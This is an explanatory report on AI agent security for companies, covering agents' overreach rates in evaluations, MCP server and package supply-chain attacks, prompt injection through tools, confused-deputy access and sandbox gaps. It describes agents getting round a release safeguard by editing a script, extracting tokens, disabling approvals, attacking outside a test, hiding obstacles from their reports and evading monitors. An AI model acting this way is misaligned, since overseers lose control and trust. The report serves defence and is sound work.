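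A model change can make a permission review outdated if the review relied, even implicitly, on what the old model was unlikely to try. Clinton advises limiting what an agent can access and do instead of trusting beliefs about the model's limits. If the agent can send messages, reviewers would also have to consider which people and agents might act on those messages. A model change is a good reason to repeat the review, but it's easy to miss because a vendor may replace the model behind a hosted agent without anyone at the company changing a setting. Anthropic's default is to enable an agent for a small group, watch the logs and then widen access.

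### How often does it happen?

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI. In one set of tests, it placed models in simulated workplace software, including email, messaging, web browsing and sales applications. The tests were meant to be difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without its default confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must stop and ask the user.

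| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

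Astra did much better than Sol. The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths without any change to the model, so written instructions can make a large difference. The policy had no measurable effect on Astra's data leaks, which stayed at a little over 4%.

OpenAI's other measurement is closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had each model produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the results of the tool calls. An automated monitor read the model's reasoning and actions and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor gave Astra a grade 3 on 34 tasks (0.063%) and Sol on 73 (0.135%), and gave neither model a 4.

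The flagged cases resemble the incidents above. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a safeguard allowed releases only from the main version of the code, so Astra edited the release script to make an exception. In a third, a user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for each one, which would have increased the damage the helper could do even after the task was over. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, the behaviour that came before the PocketOS deletion.

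#### What the rate means for one company

Suppose a company gives Astra 100,000 coding tasks a month and has the same flag rate as OpenAI. It should expect

100,000 × 0.00063 = 63

serious flags a month, or about two a day. With Sol it would expect 135. Since Astra's rate rests on only 34 flags, chance alone leaves a 95% range of about 43 to 88 a month. A flag is also not the same as an incident. Some will be false alarms, and some will concern actions that a permission rule blocks or a colleague reverses.

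The company's true rate could be well outside that range, for several reasons:

- OpenAI's tasks came from its own engineers, in its own harness. Staff who give vaguer instructions, or systems with messier permissions, would probably produce more overreach.
- OpenAI regenerated only the last turn of each conversation, and a long job gives the agent many more chances to go wrong.
- The monitor depends partly on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so some of the improvement may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.
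- Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. Leaving out the tasks where either model showed such awareness gave a similar improvement, but a model can also notice a test without writing it down.

Long-running agents are harder to keep within limits because the limits change from one task to the next. OpenAI tested this with dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra. Each agent got a series of related tasks and had to infer from business records and context what each one allowed. OpenAI found moderate scope violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten tasks in between. It found no severe violations in either version.

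### Outside tests and newer models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, judged Astra less favourably on staying within scope. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked open-source software projects, for instance by trying to get malicious code accepted. After AISI rewrote the rules to exclude the internet more explicitly, Astra did this in 2 of 500 runs.

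Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in AISI's tests Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, presumably in a different version of the exercise. This reverses the ranking in OpenAI's own tests, possibly because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is the more skilled model. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra often noted that the environment might be simulated, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary office work. Astra's reasoning is more relevant to a company. It sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and went ahead because the action seemed harmless or because no rule explicitly forbade it, much as the research model had done with the wallet.

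When Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, tested Astra at the highest reasoning setting, the model's output expressed awareness of being evaluated in about half of the runs. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

Newer models have not steadily improved. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. Astra reversed that trend in September 2026, but later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay reliably within its scope and authorisation. It was also worse at telling users accurately what it had done, though less likely to give up before a task was complete. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said that it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles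 against staying in scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Companies want both from an agent, and training for persistence may well produce more of the behaviour that caused the incidents above.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Their system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes both as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents. However, both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An agent's own summary is therefore a poor way for a company to find out whether it has overreached.

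### Falling rates and growing use

The expected damage from overreach is roughly the number of tasks, times the rate of serious overreach, times the average damage per case. In OpenAI's simulation, the rate of serious overreach fell by a factor of about 2.1 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A company that gives agents about 2.1 times as many tasks over the same period can therefore expect about as much damage as before, even if it gives them no new access.

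Use can easily grow that fast. According to Clinton, by July 2026 an internal agent was writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff submitted for review. Damage per case can grow even faster, because a single new access token may extend an agent's reach from a test environment to the live database and its backups. Halving the flag rate would not offset that increase in damage.

A company can give an agent more tasks without giving it more access. Anthropic's coding agent works in temporary virtual machines isolated from the company's production keys and accounts, and a person reviews each change before it takes effect. Clinton says Anthropic can let the agent write so much mainly because of these arrangements rather than the model's good behaviour.

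## What gets in through tools, plugins and packages?

Few companies write all the software their agents use. MCP servers, plugins and skills often come from outside suppliers. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one kind of task. Coding agents also install packages of reusable code from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python.

Anthropic warns that any outside resource an agent uses may run hostile code, as any installed software might, and may also feed hostile text to the model.

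Suppose the online shop installs an MCP server that looks up parcels with a courier company. If the server's code is malicious, it can copy any access tokens it finds on the machine, whatever the model does. Even if the code is not malicious, the server still passes on the courier's records, including delivery notes that strangers typed, and one of those notes could contain a prompt injection.

Security teams guard against hostile code by reading the source, verifying the publisher's digital signature and pinning the version, which means fixing the exact release so that a newer one can't replace it unnoticed. These checks don't address hostile text, which can arrive even through a vetted tool. A careful reviewer might catch instructions hidden in a tool's description, which normally comes with the code, but can't check text the tool will retrieve later, such as next week's delivery notes.

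Skills are harder to review than ordinary code because the agent is supposed to follow the text in them. The reviewer has to work out what an agent might do after reading a skill, not just whether it contains instructions.

### Tools that change after approval

Pinning works for a tool on the company's own machines, but a remote tool, such as an MCP server that the supplier hosts, can change at any time after the company approves it. Suppose the courier hosts the parcel server and an attacker takes it over. The attacker could rewrite the tool's description to ask for each customer's full order history along with the parcel number. The agent could receive the new description the next time it connected, without anyone at the shop installing or approving anything.

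A server can change a tool after a company has approved it, which security researchers call a "rug pull". A company can look for one by saving the tool descriptions at approval and comparing them with the current ones. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) used a quick automated version of this check, which requested a server's tool list, waited 30 seconds or called a tool, and requested the list again. This comparison would miss a server that kept the same description but started copying the data it received.

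Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its directory. It advises companies to treat any other remote server as untrusted and to test it on fake data first. A test may expose a server that is malicious from the start, but offers little protection against one that becomes malicious later.

### MCP servers on the open internet

A badly secured MCP server is a risk even if its supplier is honest, because a stranger may be able to call its tools without going through an agent. Two studies from 2026 measured how common this is.

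For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, which index internet-connected systems, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the protocol's opening message, and 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. Padilla drew on eleven sources, including code-hosting sites, package registries and directories of MCP servers, and ran four scans in July. He confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them for flaws.

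Both studies counted servers that use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Live servers confirmed | 7,973 | 640 |
| Servers without OAuth | 70% | 92% of the 414 tested |
| Servers that required no credential at all | 41% | 23% of the 464 found in one scan |
| Servers tested for further flaws | 119 | 414 |
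| Confirmed flaws | 325 | 68 |

Padilla's 92% includes servers that required a fixed token or key instead of OAuth, so it is not the share of servers with no authentication. But he found that these tokens were often predictable or empty. The 92% is probably also too high, because he did not test servers that rejected his opening messages, which would have excluded any server that required a login from the start.

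The 41% from Zhou and colleagues needs a different caution, because when they checked a random selection of the servers that required no credential, most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Its owner had left out authentication, so anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

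Servers that required a login were not safe either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. The most common flaw, found in 114 of them, let a stranger register a new program with the server and choose any address to receive its login codes. If an employee then clicked the attacker's link and approved the login, the attacker could take over the employee's session. The 119 servers were not a random sample, though. The team considered only servers that let programs register automatically, and strict corporate access controls blocked the tests on 316 of those, so the result leaves out the best-protected servers.

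Padilla's most serious finding was 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run commands on the server's machine without credentials. He identified them mainly from their names and descriptions, and sent only harmless test commands. His software also flagged 47 servers for "tool poisoning", meaning malicious instructions in a tool's name or description. He treats such category counts as estimates, and he worked alone. The 68 flaws in the table are more certain because he checked each by hand. One let callers tamper with a document search's database queries.

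Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July, 42% were gone three days later. Among those with critical flaws, only 9 of 41 (22%) had disappeared. Padilla suggests that the flawed servers are more likely to support real work, which would make them more of a concern than abandoned experiments.

Neither study could cover servers on private networks or on employees' own machines, and Padilla thinks the local ones may be the majority. A company therefore can't use the results to estimate how likely its own MCP servers are to have a flaw. The results do show how easily someone can put a server online without authentication. The protocol's first version, released in November 2024, was mainly for local connections and did not require authentication. Later revisions added OAuth, but according to Padilla, the standard quick-start tool still produced a server without authentication by default in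 July 2026.

### Attacks through trusted packages

Most of the flaws in those studies look like carelessness. In several attacks in 2026, criminals instead tampered with software that companies already trusted.

On 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The packages belong to TanStack, a popular family of open-source tools for building websites. The attacker had manipulated the project's automated release system, so the malware went out under TanStack's trusted identity, as GitLab explains in its security advisory. An outside researcher noticed within 20 to 26 minutes, and the maintainers marked the versions as unsafe within the hour, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*.

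The attack was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which used a worm, or self-spreading program, to steal developers' credentials. Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud* counts more than 170 affected packages on npm and PyPI and names OpenAI and Mistral AI among the companies breached. It advises treating any machine that installed one of the packages as fully compromised.

At OpenAI, the malware reached two employees' devices and stole a small number of credentials from the code repositories those employees could access. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that the attacker reached customer data or misused the stolen credentials. But the repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace them, and users of its Mac apps had to update by 12 June. Another victim, the monitoring company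 Grafana Labs, faced a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the breach did not extend beyond the company's GitHub environment.

The malicious TanStack packages also had valid provenance, which is a signed record of where and how a package was built. A similar attack in September hit an MCP server package called dforge-mcp. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that someone used the maintainer's account to change the source code and publish a version containing malware. The release system built and signed that version as usual. CloudSEK, the security firm that investigated, said provenance shows "where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The malware ran when someone started the MCP server, so a check that watched only the installation would have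 missed it. CloudSEK found no organisation that the attack had compromised.

A sandbox for the agent would not necessarily stop a compromised package. In October, attackers published a malicious version of the developer kit for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), the malware ran as soon as a developer installed the kit. This put it on the developer's own machine or a company server, outside Tensorlake's isolation, where it could search for credentials. In some circumstances, revoking a stolen GitHub token could also trigger code to wipe the victim's home directory, so a company that finds this malware should probably isolate the machine before it revokes the token.

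All three malicious releases were short-lived. Researchers detected the Tensorlake one after about 11 minutes, and the dforge-mcp one was the latest version for 36 minutes. A rule against installing any release less than a day old would probably have stopped all three. OpenAI was already introducing such a rule when the TanStack attack happened, but the two affected devices did not have it yet. The rule also delays urgent security fixes, and it relies on somebody else spotting the malware during the wait. Pinning would have helped too, but only for companies that had pinned an earlier version. A project pinned to the malicious release would keep installing it for as long as it stayed on the registry.

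### The fake Claude Code extension

Cursor, the company behind the agent in the PocketOS deletion, runs a marketplace of extensions for its code editor. On 29 October, the marketplace distributed a malicious copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 users received it, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

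The extension collected details about each machine and tried to give the attacker permanent remote access. Cursor's security notice, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, states that an error in the malicious code made a key step fail on nearly all machines, because the step needed administrator rights. Cursor took the whole marketplace offline and rebuilt it. It warned users that uninstalling the extension might not be enough, since the malware left scripts that kept running on their own.

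Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* traces the attack to Fireworks AI, a Cursor supplier that runs AI models for other companies. Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had given it, and the attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding agents' sessions. Some of those records contained passwords or tokens that nobody had removed, which the attacker used to get into several of Cursor's internal tools. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the attacker finally used a stolen internal credential to place the fake extension in the marketplace.

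Most of the session records dated from 2025. An agent's transcript can include any secret a user pasted in or the agent read from a file, and here the secrets were still useful many months later. The shop would face the same problem if it let an outside supplier store its support agent's conversations. Other suppliers besides Fireworks also had trouble that autumn. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported incidents in October and early November, but found no single flaw behind them all.

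### What agents add to an old problem

Attackers tampered with trusted software long before companies had agents. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* describes the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which one compromised update gave attackers a way into thousands of organisations. OpenAI's account of the TanStack attack mentions employees' devices but not agents, so it is not evidence that agents made that attack worse. There are still good reasons to expect agents to make other attacks worse.

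Agents can install packages in the middle of other work. When a developer asks a coding agent to get a project running, the agent may read the setup guide and install everything on the list. If the developer has let it act without asking, nobody sees a package's name before its code runs. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupt the agent more often, but malware that runs on installation may have finished by then. Popular packages can be vulnerable too. A flaw in npm's publishing system left more than 1,500 packages, with 10 million downloads, open to attackers (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

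Agents also tend to run where credentials are stored. Thoughtworks points out that a developer's machine holds source code, cloud credentials and live sessions. Unless a sandbox restricts it, a package the agent installs has the same access as the agent.

An agent can publish malware itself. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes an evaluation in which a Claude Mythos 5 agent found setup instructions for a package that did not exist. It published a malicious package to the public PyPI registry, where 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. One installation, by a security scanner, exposed credentials that the agent then used to enter a security company's systems. No outside attacker took part, but one could exploit the same kind of mistake by registering the missing package's name and supplying the code to everyone who follows the setup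 guide, including agents.

Malware that is already on a machine can also use the agent to stay there. SC Media reports that the worms of May and June exploited configuration files for Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI. These files can make an agent's harness run a command automatically, for example whenever somebody opens a project. Until Anthropic fixed the problem, Claude Code could run such a command from a newly downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Asking offers less protection when the project belongs to a colleague, because the user has probably trusted it already. After an infection, a company therefore has to remove the package and check its agents' configuration files, or the malware may return the next time somebody starts the agent.

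## Why do agents hold too many permissions?

Agents hold too many permissions mainly because companies grant access in advance for every task that might come up and rarely revoke it. The opposite policy, least privilege, grants only the access a task needs. Excess access increases the damage an agent can do. It often begins with the account the agent uses.

### Whose account does the agent use?

An agent has to log in to a database under some identity, and Clinton describes a spectrum of them. At one end, the agent uses a service account that does a single job, like the one behind Anthropic's incident-response agent. At the other, it uses an employee's credentials while the employee is at the keyboard. In between, it acts with a person's authority in systems that the person isn't watching.

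| | Narrow service account | Employee's full credentials | Authority delegated by an absent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Only what the company granted to that account | Everything the employee can reach | Whatever the person agreed to, often a whole mailbox or drive |
| Whether logs distinguish agent from person | Yes, the agent has its own name | Usually not, unless the harness keeps a separate log | Only if the service records which app made the request |
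| How the company revokes access | It disables the account, and no employee loses access | It resets the employee's login, which interrupts the employee too | It cancels the agent's token, once somebody has found it |

A service account is the easiest of these to control, but someone has to create it and choose its permissions. Dominik Angerer, who runs the software company Storyblok, says in IT Brew's *AI agent data access has risk potential* that most people he knows log the agent in as themselves instead. If a finance manager does this to get help with expense reports, the agent can also open the payroll.

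The payroll system then records the manager's name, whether she or her agent opened the file. To tell which of them did, the company needs a record from the harness. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can send the company's security team a record of every tool call along with the user's identity. An administrator has to set this up, and in July 2026 the same activity did not yet appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs.

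Suppose the manager connects an agent to her mailbox and asks it to chase late invoices every night. If it threatens a supplier with legal action at 3 a.m., the email carries her name, although she didn't write it and may not know about it. Clinton considers accountability most ambiguous in this arrangement. Shutting the agent down can also be slow, because somebody has to notice the problem and then find the token. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident.

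### The confused deputy

Even an agent with its own account can be a problem if it serves people with different access rights. Suppose the online shop gives all its staff an assistant that can read the HR system to answer questions about holidays and sick pay. A temporary warehouse worker asks how much the shift manager earns. The HR system would refuse the worker, but the request comes from the assistant's account, which has permission. The system returns the salary, and the assistant passes it on.

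Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to carry out a request that the requester had no authority to make. It requires no prompt injection or software flaw. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent for developers runs on company-wide credentials. Users can ask it for source code they couldn't open themselves, and so can an attacker who has taken over any user's account.

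The shop could instruct the assistant to discuss pay only with managers, but this would rely on the model to apply the rule, and the worker could claim to be a manager. A stronger solution is "on-behalf-of" authentication, in which the agent makes each request with a token limited to the user's own rights. The HR system would then refuse the worker's question as if the worker had asked directly. Goel notes that the company needs extra infrastructure to manage the tokens, that narrow tokens can complicate work, and that the agent becomes less autonomous.

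On-behalf-of tokens also give the agent broad access when the user is senior. An assistant working for the head of HR could open every personnel file, and so could an attacker who planted instructions in a CV she asked the assistant to read. It is probably safest to allow a request only if both the agent's own narrow permissions and the user's permissions cover it. In a group chat, everyone sees the answer, so a cautious company would limit the agent to information that every member may read.

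### Access that outlasts the task

Standing access is access that stays in place when no current task needs it. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) reports that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of tools at the start, based on everything its role might require. An agent only summarising documentation may therefore have a tool for making web requests. The shop's support agent might need its payment token for an hour a day, but somebody who steals the token can use it at any time.

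Agents also get access that nobody meant to give them. Code that an agent runs can usually read environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access tokens, and it may be able to reach internal services over the network. Goel calls this inherited access "ambient authority". It is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the agent's list of tools. For example, an agent given a command line for running tests could use it to read a cloud key that a colleague had left in an environment variable for another program.

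An agent can gain further access through the systems it triggers. An agent in a tightly restricted sandbox may still be able to start the company's release pipeline, the automated steps that test and publish software. Those steps run outside the sandbox, often with credentials for the live system.

Goel tested some of these risks with a simple agent based on GPT-5.1, an older model. Goel ran each scenario ten times without a defence and ten times with one. When the environment variables contained secrets, the agent leaked them in all ten runs. After Goel removed the secrets, it leaked nothing and still finished every task. In another scenario, the agent needed only to read and write files, but it used the command line in four of ten runs. Removing the command line prevented this, though the agent then completed six tasks instead of seven.

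Goel designed the scenarios to bring out the risks, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary work. Ten runs would normally be too few to trust a result of zero, but this zero is convincing because there was no secret for the agent to leak. Filtering the text the agent read was much less effective, reducing successful prompt injections only from nine in ten to five in ten.

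Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination, as with the three conditions for data theft. A reviewer who approves a database tool and a web-request tool months apart may not notice that together they could leak every customer record. Sometimes a single tool can both read data and send it out. *Almost all AI tools are now running with no oversight from IT* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the security vendor Reco examined 500 agent tools and found that 62% could both read local data and reach the internet.

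### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers used standing access to steal data from hundreds of companies at once. Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, could connect to a company's records in Salesforce, a system for managing customer data. Each connection used an OAuth token, and Drift stored many companies' tokens together.

The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account as early as March, according to CyberScoop. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, which they used from 8 August until at least 18 August to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys, according to Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce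 revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025). The 700 may include companies that lost nothing, and the 22 leave out any affected companies that did not disclose the breach. CyberScoop puts the number of organisations that lost data in the hundreds.

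The attackers had valid tokens, so they did not need to trick the chat agent or find a flaw in Salesforce. This could happen with any connected service, but agents make it more likely by giving companies a reason to connect more services.

A breach at one supplier can reach every system its product connects to. Salesloft at first indicated that the attack affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google told Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised. A company can do that quickly only if it already has a list of those connections.

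Narrower tokens would have limited what the attackers could steal, though they would not have kept them out. A sales chat agent probably has to look up accounts and record new enquiries, but it seems to have little need to export thousands of support cases, which may include passwords that customers have pasted in. Any working password in the stolen data could have given the attackers access to systems unconnected to Drift.

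### How many permissions does a task need?

Two studies from 2026 tried to find out which permissions agents' tasks require. Noyan had a language model write 600 tasks for a fictional software company with six departments. The model did not see the list of possible permissions, so that the list would not influence the tasks. A model then labelled each task with the smallest set of permissions it needed, from a list of 15. Each permission corresponded to something a company could grant or withhold, such as a token for reading Slack.

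A typical task needed two to four of the 15. In one of Noyan's examples, an engineering agent needs only one permission to summarise a page of the company's internal wiki, but its role gives it twelve others.

To check the labels, an expert independently labelled 60 of the tasks. Agreement was high (Cohen's kappa was 0.917, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but the expert and the model disagreed about 20 tasks. On review, the expert judged that ten of these disagreements were their own mistakes and eight were the model's, and left two unresolved. The same person labelled the tasks and settled the disputes, which is a weakness, but even an expert who was trying to choose minimal permissions made about as many mistakes as the model.

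Noyan also drew up a maximum set of permissions for each department, based on the company's policy. In 46 cases, a plausible task required a permission that the department didn't have. Finance staff, for example, needed the issue tracker. After Noyan corrected the policy and permissions and regenerated the tasks, only three such cases remained. A real company that writes permissions from job descriptions would probably make similar omissions, and after a few complaints it might be tempted to allow everything.

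Noyan proposes issuing permissions separately for each task. The agent would receive a permission only if its role allowed it, a classifier predicted from the user's request that the task needed it, and no rule prohibited the combination. Noyan has not yet tested this system, and the tasks are synthetic. The classifier also uses only the initial request. An agent investigating a bug may discover halfway through that it has to read and run the code, so the company would have to either interrupt the work or grant more access at the start.

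Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, test permissions by removing them. They study the rule files that tell coding agents how to work on a project, where an attacker could add an instruction to upload a private file, for instance. Their system, Aletheia, uses a language model to turn a rule file into a list of the permissions it requests. The agent then does the same task once with all of these permissions and once with each one missing, so a file that requests *n* permissions requires *n* + 1 runs. A permission counts as unnecessary if three conditions hold:

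- The result passes the tests when the agent has every permission.
- The result also passes when that permission is missing.
- Removing the permission really reduced the agent's access. Blocking one file has no effect, for example, if the agent can still read the whole folder.

Aletheia flags any rule file that requests an unnecessary permission. It flagged all 314 malicious files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

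In all of these tests, GPT-5.5 did the same small task, renaming a function. That task requires very little access, so an instruction to upload a file stands out. Such an instruction would probably be harder to detect in a task that has a legitimate reason to use the network. An unnecessary request is also not always malicious, because a permission that is useless for renaming a function may be essential for publishing the program.

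A company could test which permissions its agent needs by repeating past tasks with one permission missing each time. For an agent with 15 permissions, that means 16 runs per task, one with every permission and 15 with one missing. The company would do these runs in a copy of its systems, where emails and refunds have no real effect. But it cannot safely remove every permission that seems unnecessary in these tests. If an agent has two editing tools and either can do the job, the task succeeds when one is removed but fails when both are.

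### Agents the company never approved

A company can't narrow access that it doesn't know about. Employees can now connect personal agents, such as OpenAI's dots, to their work accounts. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, a dot can work with more than 4,000 apps, has its own computer in the cloud, and can control the user's PC if they connect it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December 2026 that dots were available worldwide on Plus, a subscription for individuals. An employer has no administrative control over an employee's private subscription.

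Some companies may also have dots without choosing to. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* states that dots became available by default in eligible Enterprise workspaces from 18 November unless an administrator opted out.

OpenAI's dots can use saved passwords without revealing them to the model, their background research tools are read-only, and they have rules about when to ask for approval. But according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the user chooses which apps to connect and what the dot may do alone. An employee with a private subscription therefore decides how much of the company's data the agent can reach.

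Connecting an agent can take a single click on "Allow", and most Microsoft 365 set-ups do nothing to stop it, according to *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026). Heaton describes how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, gave a personal agent read-only access to his bank accounts and told it to send a monthly report to a private group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". The agent instead posted his balance, savings and largest expenses in his company's "Exec-team" Slack channel. It could post there because all his agents shared the same connections, including the work Slack connection he had set up for a different agent.

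The reverse mistake would put company data in a private chat. Clinton thinks the most likely problem with agents for many organisations is a data leak through a personal agent that connects separate systems without enough oversight.

The number of employees who have done this is hard to estimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used AI tools that their employer hadn't approved. That figure covers all AI tools, so the share who have connected an agent to a work account is probably much smaller. *What employee adoption of Shadow AI is telling the enterprise* (Greyling, 2026) cites Microsoft research in which some employees used unapproved tools because they already knew them, and others because their employer offered no alternative. Clinton also blames slow approval processes.

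A ban would not remove those reasons, and employees might hide what they use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises companies to try to reduce unapproved use rather than eliminate it. A company can still control which apps connect to its systems by requiring an administrator to approve new ones and by reviewing existing ones. Slack's *Review app and agent access* describes a dashboard that shows which apps and agents can act on a person's behalf and which are idle. A review like this could miss an agent that works through an employee's browser, because the agent uses the employee's own session and may never appear as a separate app.

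### Why companies seldom narrow access

People who set up agents have good reason to grant generous access. If an agent has too little access, its work stops and somebody complains, while excess access causes no inconvenience until something goes wrong. An agent's needs are also hard to predict. 1Password, which sells password management software, points out that agents often start with one task and then expand into new files and services.

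Sometimes the narrow permission a company wants does not exist. The shop might want its agent to read only emails about orders, but its email provider might only offer access to the whole mailbox. Rules against combining certain permissions can also be too broad. Noyan gives the example of a rule that stops any agent with database access from making web requests, which would also block harmless requests to the company's internal systems unless the rule could distinguish internal addresses from external ones.

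Whoever removes an agent's access later takes a risk. The employee who set up the connection may have left, and nobody may know whether a monthly report still depends on it. Revoking the access could break something important, while leaving it in place seems harmless. Formal reviews don't necessarily help, because a risk register reviewed quarterly goes out of date when systems change faster than that, as Clinton notes.

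Noyan suggests using an "observe-only" mode to find out what stricter rules would break. The agent keeps all the permissions its role allows, but the system records each time it uses one that the stricter rules would have denied. A company could do this for a month before withdrawing any permissions, although it would miss those the agent needs only once a year, such as for closing the accounts.

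## Where do companies' sandboxes fail?

Even an agent with narrow permissions needs a working sandbox if it runs code. A sandbox can fail without any flaw in the isolation software. Someone may have left it off, given it extra privileges, or let programs outside it act on the agent's output. The company then relies on a limit that isn't enforced. Published tests of agent products keep finding the same few weaknesses, but they don't show how common these are among companies.

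### No isolation at all

A company's agents may run without a sandbox even if the product comes with one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on. On Windows, it works only inside an added Linux environment. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs the agent's commands without a sandbox instead of stopping. An administrator can prevent these failures by turning the sandbox on centrally and enabling `failIfUnavailable`, a setting that makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start.

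When Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues examined the code of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, in February, its main session also ran outside any sandbox by default (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). OpenClaw usually has all the rights of the person running it, including the right to change its own configuration, so a prompt injection could in theory make it turn off its security features.

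Companies may also mistake written rules for enforced limits. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write in Claude Code's instruction files with the product's built-in controls. An automated classifier matched 16.6% of the rules to a control. People who checked a sample found that only about 35% of the classifier's matches were right and that it had missed none, so the true share is probably closer to 5%. A rule such as "never commit secrets" has no match because Claude Code's permission rules don't inspect the content of files. To enforce a rule that has no match, the company has to change the agent's access. For example, it can enforce "read the live database but never write to it" by giving the agent a read-only database account.

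### Containers with too many privileges

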